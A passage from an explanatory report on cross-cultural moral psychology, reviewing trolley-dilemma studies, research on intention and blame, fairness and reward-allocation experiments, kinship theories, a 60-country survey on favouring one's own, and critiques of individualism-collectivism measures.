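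Players also have to choose, so they can't answer that the car should draw lots or that age shouldn't count. Someone who rejects all comparisons between victims may always keep the car going straight, and their clicks will look the same as those of someone with no view about age.

The game's most serious limitation for comparing sociocentric and individualistic reasoning is that the victims are strangers to the player and to each other. Awad and colleagues did not vary the relationship because their earlier work had found that it had little effect, but they acknowledge in the accepted manuscript of their article that only Americans took part in that work. The game therefore can't test what people think a daughter owes her parents, and one would most expect societies to disagree about duties like this.

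The links with individualism are also only between national averages. More individualistic countries could have a stronger preference for saving the greater number even if, within each country, the more individualistic players cared less about numbers.

### One death to prevent five

The same website later offered three older puzzles, known as trolley problems, in which a man can save five people from a runaway railway car, but one other person will die as a result. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reported the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. The last column of the table gives the average across countries.

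| Dilemma | How the one person dies | Would make the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The man diverts the car to a side track, where it hits someone | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, but the car hits someone there and stops | 72% |
| Footbridge | The man pushes a large person off a bridge into the car's path, which slows it down | 51% |

In Switch, the death is a side effect, because the five would still survive if the person on the side track jumped clear. In Footbridge, the man needs the victim's body to slow the car and has to use his own strength to kill. Loop is in between, since the body stops the car but the man only flips a switch.

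In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice someone in Switch, then in Loop, then in Footbridge. Earlier evidence for the full ordering was weaker. In a project covering 19 countries, the difference between Switch and Loop was statistically significant in only 11, and in two countries with very small samples it was slightly reversed. In the newer data, the gap between Switch and Loop varied less among countries with larger samples, which suggests that much of the apparent variation was noise. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples, so people in different places probably do differ in how much worse they consider pushing someone.

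Awad and colleagues infer that the ordering comes from basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms. A later paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, objects that they give no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because every society has to stop its members from attacking one another and might teach a particular horror of pushing people to their deaths for that reason alone. People everywhere would then give the same ordering because they had learned similar norms. Still, the ordering makes it unlikely that the distinction between pushing a person and flipping a switch exists only in individualist societies.

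### Why are some countries less willing?

Countries differed much more in how willing people were to make the sacrifice at all. As in earlier studies, Americans were far more willing than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so researchers who compared only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West. Willingness also varied a great deal among Asian countries.

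Awad and colleagues thought relational mobility might explain some of this variation. In other research, participants trusted people less if they endorsed sacrifice in trolley problems, and were less likely to choose them as partners. Where mobility is low and friends are hard to replace, it is risky to be known as someone who would push a man off a bridge, and people may eventually find the idea unthinkable. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, because where everyone is free to find new friends, people have to compete for them and might be more anxious to seem trustworthy.

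The data favoured the first prediction. In the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, the correlation between mobility and willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. It came mostly from Asian countries, where the correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. However, there were so few of these countries that the true correlation for Loop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

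This suggests that some of what looks like a difference in values between collectivist and individualist societies may depend on how easily people can replace their friends. However, the evidence is still only a correlation between countries, and researchers had shown the effect on trust only in Western societies, where mobility is high. Iyad Rahwan, who co-authored the study, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

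The sample was also lopsided. Of the 20,000 or so people who gave details about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They were mostly secular and leaned left. Young people have become more accepting of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge, so the 51% figure may be too high for the whole population.

Findings from more remote communities are less consistent. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes research in which indigenous people from the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. Relational mobility would predict this if people in the valley have few chances to find new friends. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a farming people in Nicaragua. According to the same paper, people in small-scale societies tend to live among kin and deal mostly with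 people they know well, which should make a bad reputation especially damaging. Either relational mobility works differently there, or it is not the main influence on how people answer.

### Does collectivism make people more reluctant to kill?

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested the influence of collectivism on moral judgements with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and main analyses before they collected the data. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one works, which is tempting with dozens of countries and several measures of culture.

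Bago and colleagues started from an American experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which people were especially reluctant to approve of a sacrifice when the killer both used personal force, such as a push, and intended the death as the means of saving the others. Bago's team predicted that this combination would matter more in collectivist cultures, because they thought that contemplating such an act makes people feel guilt or shame, and that people in those cultures may feel these emotions more often and more intensely. Each participant rated one dilemma about a trolley and one about a speedboat on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

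Personal force on its own lowered the ratings in all three clusters of countries. In the trolley dilemmas, the drop was 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the smaller Western drop may not mean that Westerners mind pushing less. Intention also made a clear difference in all three clusters.

In Western countries, combining force and intention had a clear extra effect. In the trolley dilemmas, force lowered ratings by 1.23 points more when the death was intended than when it was a side effect. In Eastern and Southern countries, the evidence for this extra effect depended on the dilemma and on which participants the researchers included.

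The test of collectivism's effect was inconclusive. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival, and treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence. For the prediction about country-level collectivism, the factors were 1.2 with the trolley and 0.9 with the speedboat, so the data fitted the prediction about as well as they fitted no effect. Results from questionnaires about participants' own collectivism and individualism were also inconclusive. The study therefore does not prove that collectivism makes no difference.

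The result was weak partly because the registered rules excluded 81% of the participants. More than half already knew dilemmas of this kind, and others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing, which was twice as common in Eastern countries as in Western ones. The researchers had wanted 1,800 people per cluster to test force and intention together, but in the trolley dilemmas they had only 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern. When they included everyone, they found moderate evidence for their prediction in two of the comparisons, one with countries' collectivism for the speedboat and the other with individuals' collectivism for the trolley. They had not planned this analysis, so it justifies little more than running another test.

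Bago and colleagues also expected people in collectivist countries to be less willing to accept sacrifice in general, but found no evidence that they were. They found strong evidence that people who scored high on "vertical" individualism, the competitive kind that values winning and status, considered sacrifice more acceptable. Valuing competition is very different from believing in individual rights, which might be expected to make people less willing to push a man off a bridge.

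### Does it matter whether the person meant it?

People who judge a killing usually want to know whether it was deliberate, but most of the evidence for this came from large industrial societies. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, such as the Hadza, the Himba and the Tsimane. The other two, Los Angeles and a rural community called Storozhnitsa, were Western.

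Participants heard about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate, and in others it was an accident, such as tripping and hitting someone or mistaking another person's bag for one's own. Other versions didn't state the person's intention but gave them a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants judged how bad the act was, whether the person should be punished, and what others would think of them.

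Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when a person meant to do wrong or had a motive. This effect of intention was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. With only about 32 people per society, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in the last two places, but intention is very unlikely to have mattered as much there as in Los Angeles.

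The kind of offence also mattered. Intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 for theft and by 7 for the poisoned well, but only by about 1.5 for the food taboo. Barrett and colleagues found that societies differed most about theft and hardly at all about the taboo, where intention mattered little in any society.

This doesn't look like a difference between collectivist and individualist societies. People in all eight small communities presumably depend on kin and neighbours more than people in Los Angeles do, yet intention had a clear effect in six of them. The explanation for Yasawa may be more local. Anthropologists have reported that people in parts of the Pacific consider it improper, in some contexts, to speculate about other people's reasons for acting. Someone who follows this norm might understand that a man took the wrong bag by mistake and still think it wrong to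 take that into account when judging him.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe something similar in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer the punishment, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch looked at how people reasoned about other wrongs, and then again at incest, and found that they still understood the role of intention well. In the case of incest, they were also thinking about what would happen to their society, which worried them much more than who was to blame.

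An interviewer who asks only how bad an act was, or whether someone should be punished, can easily misread a harsh answer about an accident. The respondent may think that the person who caused it is wicked, or only that he should put things right. Western societies also make people pay for damage they did not intend. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* observes that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. Societies may therefore differ less in whether they understand intentions than in which matters they think should be judged by intentions.

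### Shared rankings and different decisions

The ranking of cases is mostly the same across these studies. People judge pushing someone to his death to be worse than diverting a trolley towards him, and where intention affects blame, they judge deliberate harm to be worse than accidental harm. They differ on how much worse, and therefore on what they would do or whom they would punish. In Footbridge, where the average was close to half, moderate differences between countries are enough to put majorities on opposite sides, even though everyone agrees that it is the hardest of the three cases. A rule for what to do needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and people disagree about the threshold.

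The strongest agreement comes from people who answered questions online, most of whom were young and educated in the samples where researchers had that information. When Barrett and colleagues visited small communities in person, they found large differences even in how people judged accidental harm. It is too early to call any of these rankings universal, though the one from Switch to Footbridge is the strongest candidate so far. National individualism correlates with some of the differences in the Moral Machine, but the evidence that it causes them is weak, and no one in these studies had to choose between a stranger and a parent.

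## Does fairness mean the same treatment for everyone?

Suppose the daughter stays at home, and years later she and her two brothers have to divide their parents' house. They could take a third each, or she could get more because she did the caring, or the younger brother could get more because he has no job. Each division has some claim to be fair, so people who want to be fair can still disagree about which to choose. How far people may favour their own is a separate question. Most of us think the three may keep the house in the family even if strangers nearby have nowhere to live, but knowing a person's view on that wouldn't help us much to predict how he would divide the house.

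### Equal shares, earned shares and needs

Psychologists call the equal thirds "equality" and the reward for caring "equity", which here means that each person's reward is proportional to their contribution. The larger share for the jobless brother is a division by need. *Justice for All?* (Morris and Leung, 1999) reviews how people in different countries choose among these rules, mostly at work. Early theorists assumed that people generally apply equity to pay and bonuses. Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that the choice depends on people's goals, with equity used for productivity, equality for harmony, and need for personal welfare.

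If collectivist societies care more about harmony within the group, their members should prefer equal shares. In the early 1980s, Kwok Leung and Michael Bond tested this idea by comparing Chinese and North American participants. The Chinese participants generally rewarded contribution when their partner was an outsider, as North Americans did, but with an insider their choice depended on who had done more of the work.

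Suppose, for example, that two friends earn $100 together and one does 70% of the work. If the Chinese participant did 70%, he splits the money equally and takes $50, although equity would have given him $70. If he did only 30%, he follows equity and takes $30, although an equal split would have given him $50. In both cases, he picks the rule that gives his friend more. Leung and Bond had predicted generosity towards insiders, which describes the result better than a preference for equality does.

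A review co-written by Leung reports studies in other collectivist societies that did not fit the pattern. Leung and Iwawaki found no difference in how Japanese, Korean and American participants divided rewards. Marin found that Indonesians and Americans both preferred equity, whether the recipients were strangers, friends or relatives. Kim, Park and Suzuki found that Koreans divided rewards more equally than Japanese people did, and that the Japanese did not differ from Americans. Hui, Triandis and Yee measured each participant's own collectivism and found that it did not adequately explain why Chinese participants were more generous than Americans.

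*Reward Allocation and Culture*, Ronald Fischer and Peter Smith's 2003 meta-analysis of the cross-cultural experiments, reached a similar conclusion. A country's individualism was a poor predictor of whether its people preferred equity to equality, and its acceptance of hierarchy was a better one. People who accept differences in rank may also accept differences in pay, which would explain this result.

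In two studies from the 1980s, Indians relied on need more than Americans did when dividing resources. Leung suggested that where resources are obviously scarce, people worry more about whether someone will have enough than about keeping the peace. If he is right, Americans who grew up among people without enough to eat might divide things the same way, so the difference may be due as much to circumstances as to moral outlook.

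People who agree on equity can still disagree about what counts as a contribution. Morris and Leung describe a manager who gives an older employee a larger bonus than a younger and more productive colleague. This breaks the equity rule if only output counts, but may follow it exactly if years of loyal service count too. An observer could easily think people disagree about whether to reward merit when they actually disagree about what a firm owes its long-serving staff.

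### Children who turn down sweets

Psychologists have also studied when children acquire such rules, because the adults in these experiments have had decades to learn what their employers and neighbours expect. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake et al., 2015) tested more than 800 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided some sweets between the two children, and one of them could accept or reject the division. If that child rejected it, neither child got anything.

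In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. The researchers found that only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also rejected divisions that gave them more. Rejecting the larger share is better evidence of a norm of equality, because the child gives up an advantage to avoid an unequal split. A child who rejects the smaller share may care about equality or may just hate to see someone else do better. Since Uganda is one of the three countries, it is hard to describe the norm as a product of individualist societies. Accepting the larger share does not prove that a child is greedy, since in some communities throwing away food may seem worse than an unequal split, and the children might expect to share the sweets later.

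In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello had pairs of children play a fishing game in which one child caught more than the other, and then divide the rewards. German children divided them almost exactly in proportion to what each had caught. Children of the Samburu, Kenyan herders among whom elders hold authority, did not take merit into account. Children of the ≠Akhoe Hai||om, a Namibian people with a tradition of hunting, gathering and sharing, divided the rewards more equally than either of the other groups and considered merit only slightly.

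Both African communities are small and close-knit, yet their children differed from each other as well as from the German children. The study compared only three communities, which also differ in schooling, wealth and much else, so it can't show which feature of a society leads children to reward merit. Still, its results make it hard to believe that every child spontaneously thinks a bigger catch entitles someone to a bigger share.

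### The ultimatum game

Economists study division in a simpler setting, where nobody has earned the money or has a special need for it. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the proposer has $100 and offers $30, the second player can accept, leaving the proposer with $70, or refuse, leaving both with nothing. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer as little as possible. In practice, students in rich countries usually offer between 40% and 50%, and often refuse offers below about 20%.

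Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his team ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely refused low offers. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

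Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets, and in those where people depended more on cooperating outside the family to make a living, as whale hunters do. In a later study of another set of communities, Henrich and his colleagues found higher offers where people bought more of their food and where they belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam). They suggested that markets and these religions both spread norms for treating strangers fairly, markets because people constantly deal with strangers and religions because believers think a god is watching.

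These are correlations, and people who already treat strangers well may find it easier to trade and more natural to join a religion that includes outsiders. A high offer in the ultimatum game may also reflect prudence as well as fairness, because a selfish proposer who expects people to refuse low offers will make a high one. Still, the results suggest that people can depend on a group in different ways. The Machiguenga traditionally live in scattered family households, while the Lamalera need a whole crew to catch a whale, so they have very different experience of sharing with people outside the family.

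### Would you lie for a friend?

A close friend is driving you through a city when he hits a pedestrian. He was doing at least 35 miles an hour where the limit is 20, and there are no other witnesses. His lawyer tells you that he may avoid serious trouble if you swear in court that he was doing 20.

This story, often called the passenger's dilemma, comes from work on business culture. In *Riding the Waves of Culture*, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner (1997) contrasted "universalist" societies, where people think rules should apply to everyone alike, with "particularist" ones, where what is right depends more on who is involved. In this report's terms, the first have an impartial morality, which applies the same standard to strangers and to one's own people, and the second have a partial morality, which gives one's own people more. *Radio broadcast by Fons Trompenaars and Charles Hampden Turner*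 (2012), a blog's copy of notes to a BBC programme, reports that the two men put the dilemma to 15,000 managers in 28 countries. Almost all the North Americans and northern Europeans said they would put the law first, compared with 70% of the French and the Japanese, and two thirds of the Venezuelans said they would lie.

These famous numbers are weak evidence. Managers are richer and better educated than most people in their countries, and in Haidt's interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, adults' answers differed more by class than by city. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner also ran a consulting firm that, according to strategy+business, grew by 40% a year because of demand for advice about cultural differences. The firm gave them good access to managers, but also a commercial reason to find large differences.

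The question is ambiguous. In the version on the cover of Trompenaars (2003), *Did the Pedestrian Die?*, readers choose whether the friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect them to give the lower speed. Someone could think that a friend has some right to expect this and still refuse to lie under oath. The story also leaves out how badly the pedestrian was hurt, which explains the book's title, and people who imagine a minor injury may answer differently from those who imagine a death. Someone who expects a corrupt court or a brutal sentence may lie to prevent an injustice, not because they put friendship above fairness.

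France and Japan have the same figure, although France is usually classed as individualist and Japan as collectivist. So even taken at face value, the results don't neatly separate the two kinds of society.

### Tight families and distant strangers

Several economists and anthropologists think that the history of the family explains more than a general scale of individualism does. Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, used an ethnographic record of 1,311 ethnic groups to build an index of how tightly kinship bound people in preindustrial societies. A society scores higher if people lived in extended families, if married couples stayed with parents, if people traced descent through lineages, and if clans lived together. Enke then matched these historical groups to people alive today.

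His theory is about how people get others to cooperate. Someone who farms, trades and borrows within a large family can rely on relatives to watch one another and on shame to deter cheats. Someone with a small family has to deal with strangers, whom the family cannot watch, and will do better if both sides have learned to treat outsiders honestly. Parents therefore teach their children the morality that is useful in their kind of society.

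The evidence mostly fits the theory. In the historical records, groups with tight kinship placed more emphasis on loyalty to the local community, and their members considered violence against outsiders more acceptable, relative to violence against insiders. In the World Values Survey, people from countries with tighter ancestral kinship report a larger gap between how much they trust family, neighbours and acquaintances and how much they trust strangers, foreigners and people of other religions. Between countries, this gap is about 1.5 country-level standard deviations larger at the top of the kinship index than at the bottom. Between ethnic groups in the same country, the difference is about 0.4 individual-level standard deviations, which is a different scale. The second comparison matters more for the theory because it holds national laws and institutions constant.

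But trust is not a moral judgement. A woman who trusts her cousin more than a stranger may be right about which of them will repay her. Enke measures morality more directly with a questionnaire in which people rate how relevant such things as rights and loyalty are when they decide what is right. In this data, a country's ancestral kinship had a correlation of only 0.28 with its preference for communal over universal values, and the respondents had chosen to visit a website about their morals. To reduce the problem of self-selection, Enke also compared 28,432 immigrants with others living in the same country.

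In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) extend the theory to the medieval Church. They argue that the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church broke up Europe's clans by forbidding marriage between cousins, at one time even sixth cousins, and by encouraging couples to set up their own households. They find that countries that spent longer under this Church have looser kinship ties today and people who are more individualistic and more trusting of strangers.

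One of their measures is how many parking fines diplomats at the United Nations left unpaid while they had immunity. Diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get a ticket and less likely to pay it, according to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard University account of the research. This is a better measure than most because it doesn't rely on a questionnaire, although diplomats aren't typical citizens. The researchers also used the passenger's dilemma, with data from 43 countries. They compared the answers with two measures of kinship, an index of family customs and the rate of cousin marriage, and found no significant correlation with one of them. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to a small sample dominated by European countries, where kinship varies little. They also acknowledge that, without a decisive natural experiment,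 they can't firmly establish that the Church caused any of these differences.

### Splitting $1,000 with a stranger

Trust, fines and loyalty are all indirect signs of how much people favour their own. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, measured this more directly by asking about 64,000 people in 60 countries how they would divide money, using samples designed to represent each country's population. Interviewers, mostly by telephone, asked people to imagine dividing all of $1,000, or an equivalent sum in local currency, between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or their ethnic background. Each person answered for two of these five relationships, then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger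 from anywhere in the world.

The score is the percentage that goes to the more distant person. Suppose a woman gives $800 to a relative and $200 to a stranger, then $600 to a neighbour and $400 to a stranger. Her domestic score is 30%. If she then gives $600 to a compatriot and $400 to a foreigner, her foreign score is 40%, and her overall score is the average of the two, 35%. A perfectly impartial person scores 50%. The woman can't keep any of the money, so the score doesn't measure generosity. A miser who splits the money equally scores higher than someone who gives half her income to charity but favours her sister.

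People everywhere favoured their own on average, and in 55 of the 60 countries they favoured relatives most. Half of all the decisions were equal splits, and 15% gave the stranger nothing. National averages ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia.

That is a wide range, but a person's country is a poor predictor of his or her score. Differences between countries account for 8.4% of the variation among individuals, which implies that the spread of scores within countries is roughly three times as large as the spread of national averages. Overall, about 27% of people split equally and 6% gave everything to the closer person. Some of the spread must be noise, partly because different people answered about different relationships, but there would have to be a great deal of noise for nationality to be a good guide to whether someone favours people close to them.

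The ranking of countries also conflicts with the common view that the West is especially impartial. Germans gave strangers a smaller share than South Koreans did, and Americans gave a smaller share than Nigerians did. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial. Western Europeans stood out mainly in how evenly they divided money between compatriots and foreigners, whereas people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more impartial when dividing it within their own country. A society can therefore treat its citizens alike but strongly favor them over foreigners, or treat compatriots and foreigners alike but favor some compatriots over others.

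The survey also provides a new test of the theory about kinship. The table shows how four features of a country correlate with its average score. A negative number means that people gave less to the more distant person.

| Feature of the country | Correlation | Correlation after adjusting for income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Tight ancestral kinship | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins | −0.32 | −0.44 |
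| Ancestral reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Irrigation is on the list because farmers who share canals have to cooperate closely with their neighbours. All four correlations have the sign the theories predict, but the simple one for kinship is weak enough to be due to chance. It becomes clear only when the researchers compare countries with similar incomes. This adjustment is reasonable because rich countries tend to have looser kinship but are slightly less impartial, so the correlations of kinship and income with impartiality partly mask each other. Still, a theory has weaker support if its evidence depends on this adjustment, and Cappelen and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes impartiality.

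People who divided the imaginary money equally were 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave strangers nothing. This is modest evidence that the answers reflect real behavior. In 11% of the decisions, people gave more to the stranger than to the closer person. The researchers concluded that many of them had probably mixed up the two, and reversed some of these answers. Most of the results were similar without this correction.

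### Is favouring one's own people unfair?

Treating the score out of 50 as a measure of fairness would put Ethiopia near the top and China at the bottom. It would also imply that people who give their relatives more know what fairness requires but don't do it because of affection.

If people saw favouring those close to them as a moral lapse, reminding them about morality should make them more impartial. Cappelen and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents to divide the money as they thought "morally right". The share given to the closer person, about 63%, fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference either, so they were probably not favouring relatives because they thought them more deserving. Many people evidently consider it right to give their own people more, though they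 could be mistaken or inventing a principle to excuse a preference.

Defenders of partial morality can reply that we owe loyalty to the people close to us. If fairness means giving people what they are owed, and I owe my brother more than I owe a stranger, then splitting the money equally is unfair to my brother. Enke describes a version of this view in Confucian thought, which compares the family to a single body whose members must share with one another and favour one another over outsiders. A Chinese respondent who gives her brother $800 may therefore be following a rule that she takes as seriously as others take equal treatment. In Miller and Bersoff's dilemmas, Indian participants gave more weight than Americans did to a friend's claim when it conflicted with justice, and they may have reasoned in a similar way.

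A supporter of impartial morality can accept much of this. "Everyone should look after their own parents" is a rule that applies to everyone, and a daughter who follows it accepts that other people's parents are owed the same care by their own children. A useful test is whether someone who favours her own family accepts that others may favour theirs, even when she loses out. If she gives her brother a job but complains when a rival hires his cousin, she isn't following a principle of loyalty. The survey had no question about this, so a low score may reflect either plain favouritism or a principle that the respondent would apply to everyone.

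What someone is giving away also matters. The argument that loyalty is owed works best when people are giving their own money, time or affection. The $1,000 belonged to the respondent in the story, and neither recipient had a prior claim to it. But the pedestrian has a claim to the passenger's truthful testimony, and the court relies on the passenger to give it. Loyalty may oblige you to pay for your friend's lawyer, visit him in prison and look after his children, but it is much harder to see how it could entitle him to a lie that harms the pedestrian, or entitle an official's relatives to public jobs.

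Partial morality can also produce unfair results even when everyone follows it sincerely. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers behind the work on the Church, said that looser kinship is not better and that there are "trade-offs". The Harvard account gives the example of the financial safety net that tight families provide. But this protects only people who have a family, and it is stronger in families that have money. An old man without children may be left alone even if all his neighbours fulfil their duties to their own parents, because caring for him is nobody's duty.

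## How much does the contrast explain?

A country's individualism poorly predicted whether its people preferred equal or earned shares, and the largest planned test of whether collectivism makes people more reluctant to kill was inconclusive. The contrast between collectivist and individualist societies may explain little about morality, or it may explain a good deal and the researchers measured it poorly. To tell which, we need to know which questions the measures use and how much countries' scores differ.

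### What the scores measure

The best-known country scores come from Geert Hofstede, who surveyed employees of a single multinational corporation in 39 countries in the 1970s. His questions about individualism were about work, and compared how much people valued personal time and choice with how much they valued job security and training. He treated collectivism as the absence of individualism. He also warned that his scores couldn't explain the behaviour of individuals and would change with economic conditions. Japanese workers had already become more individualistic between his two rounds of data. Many later researchers still used his scores to explain whatever difference they had found between two countries.

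Others give people questionnaires. In 2002, Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, sorted these into 27 distinct scales. Nearly all the individualism scales include questions about personal independence, and most of the collectivism scales include statements about duty to one's group, such as "I would help, within my means, if a relative were in financial difficulty". The rest of their content varies. Some individualism scales include questions about whether people like their privacy. More than half of the collectivism scales include questions about whether people like working in groups, but a woman who hates group projects may still think that abandoning her parents would be unforgivable. Most of the questions are about what a person is like or enjoys, and hardly any are about what is right.

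### How large are the differences?

Oyserman and colleagues combined 50 studies that compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries. They expressed each gap between group averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their own group's average. If that spread is 10 points and two countries average 50 and 55, the gap is 0.5. They called a gap below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large. The table gives the results for eight places that more than one study covered. A minus sign means the gap went the other way, and an asterisk means it was too small to distinguish from zero.

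| | Less individualistic than Americans by | More collectivist than Americans by |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| China | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Korea | 0.39 | 0.06* |
| India | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Japan | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Indonesia | 0.08* | 0.30 |
| Germany | 0.01* | −0.07* |

Americans tended to be more individualistic and less collectivist than people elsewhere. Nigerians, Israelis and Taiwanese scored about a full standard deviation higher than Americans on collectivism, which is a large gap. But Koreans were no more collectivist than Americans, and the Japanese were very slightly less so across 17 comparisons, even though psychologists have often used both countries as examples of collectivist societies.

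The results are also evidence against placing societies on a single line from collectivist to individualist. Across 46 countries, the size of a country's gap with the United States on individualism was almost unrelated to the size of its gap on collectivism (rank correlation 0.10). Overall, Latin Americans were as individualistic as Americans and more collectivist.

The results depended heavily on which questions a scale contained. Americans came out 0.49 more individualistic than the Japanese when the scale included questions about being unique, but the Japanese came out 0.66 more individualistic when it didn't. People in Hong Kong were more collectivist than Americans on most scales, but less collectivist on those that had questions about a sense of belonging to groups. In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske (2002) wrote that small differences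 in scales or samples had produced markedly different results. He thought this instability challenged the validity of the two concepts.

Oyserman and colleagues found another, less convincing sign of trouble in the quality of the scales. On scales whose questions agreed well, Americans were 0.12 more collectivist than the Japanese, while on poorer scales the gap was only 0.01. They call this a dramatic reversal and infer that the better and poorer scales measure different things. But random error shrinks a real difference towards zero, so one would expect a smaller gap on the poorer scales.

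More than 80% of the studies used undergraduates, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Students may be more individualistic than other people in their countries, which would hide some of the difference between countries. The gap in individualism between Americans and Japanese was somewhat larger among non-students. But the gap in collectivism between Americans and Chinese was larger among students, perhaps because the Chinese non-students were mainly business managers.

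The contrast seemed to do better at predicting how people think than at describing their values. Oyserman and colleagues report large effects on whether people explain someone's behaviour by character or by circumstances. But only 87 of the 170 studies they reviewed on such psychological effects measured individualism or collectivism. The rest compared people from two countries and assumed that the contrast explained any differences. Many of the studies on explaining behaviour compared Americans with Koreans, whose collectivism scores hardly differ. Something about the two countries presumably causes the difference in their explanations, but these studies don't show that it is collectivism.

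### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

Defenders of the contrast have a good explanation for at least some of the missing differences. People usually rate themselves against the people around them. Steven Heine and colleagues described this reference-group problem in 2002.

Suppose two women rate the statement "I keep in close touch with my family" from 1 to 7. The first lives in a country where most people phone their parents every day. She phones three times a week, feels rather neglectful, and gives herself a 3. The second lives in a country where most people phone once a month. She phones every week and gives herself a 6, twice the first woman's score for a third of the calls. If everyone rated themselves against local habits in this way, both countries would average about 4, however different their habits were.

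Research comparing China and the United States, which Oyserman and colleagues cite, suggests that people in China rate individualism more extremely because even a little of it stands out there. Taiwanese participants presumably compared themselves with their neighbours too, but they still scored more than a standard deviation above Americans on collectivism. The reference-group problem is a reason to think that the true gaps are larger than the measured ones, but it doesn't explain why the gap in collectivism disappeared in Japan but not in Taiwan.

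Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy*, complain that researchers often blame their samples or questionnaires when an expected difference doesn't appear, which makes the theory impossible to refute. A better response is to ask questions whose answers depend less on local standards. Asking people to divide an imaginary $1,000 does this fairly well, because giving a stranger $400 of it is the same choice in Lagos and Seoul.

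### Seven contrasts in place of one

Vignoles and colleagues also thought that researchers had settled too early on what to measure. In 1991, the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama had proposed that Western cultures encourage an independent view of the self, as separate from others and stable, and that most other cultures encourage an interdependent view, as connected to others and changing with the situation. Researchers turned this into questionnaires with one score for independence and one for interdependence. Vignoles and colleagues instead gave 62 varied statements to 2,924 students, nearly all in high school, in 16 countries and looked at which answers went together. They found seven separate contrasts:

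| Area of life | Independent | Interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Being different | Being similar |
| Experiencing oneself | Self-contained | Connected to others |
| Making decisions | Deciding for oneself | Open to others' influence |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliant | Relying on others |
| Moving between settings | Staying the same | Adapting |
| Communicating | Expressing oneself | Keeping harmony |
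| Handling conflicts of interest | Self-interest | Commitment to others |

Nobody can be at both ends of the same row, but a person's place in one row barely predicts their place in another. No two contrasts had a correlation above about 0.16. The daughter with the job offer might make her own decisions and pay her own way, yet feel her father's pain as her own and put her family's interests first. A single scale would place her near the middle, alongside a woman who is near the middle of every row, though the two would want very different advice.

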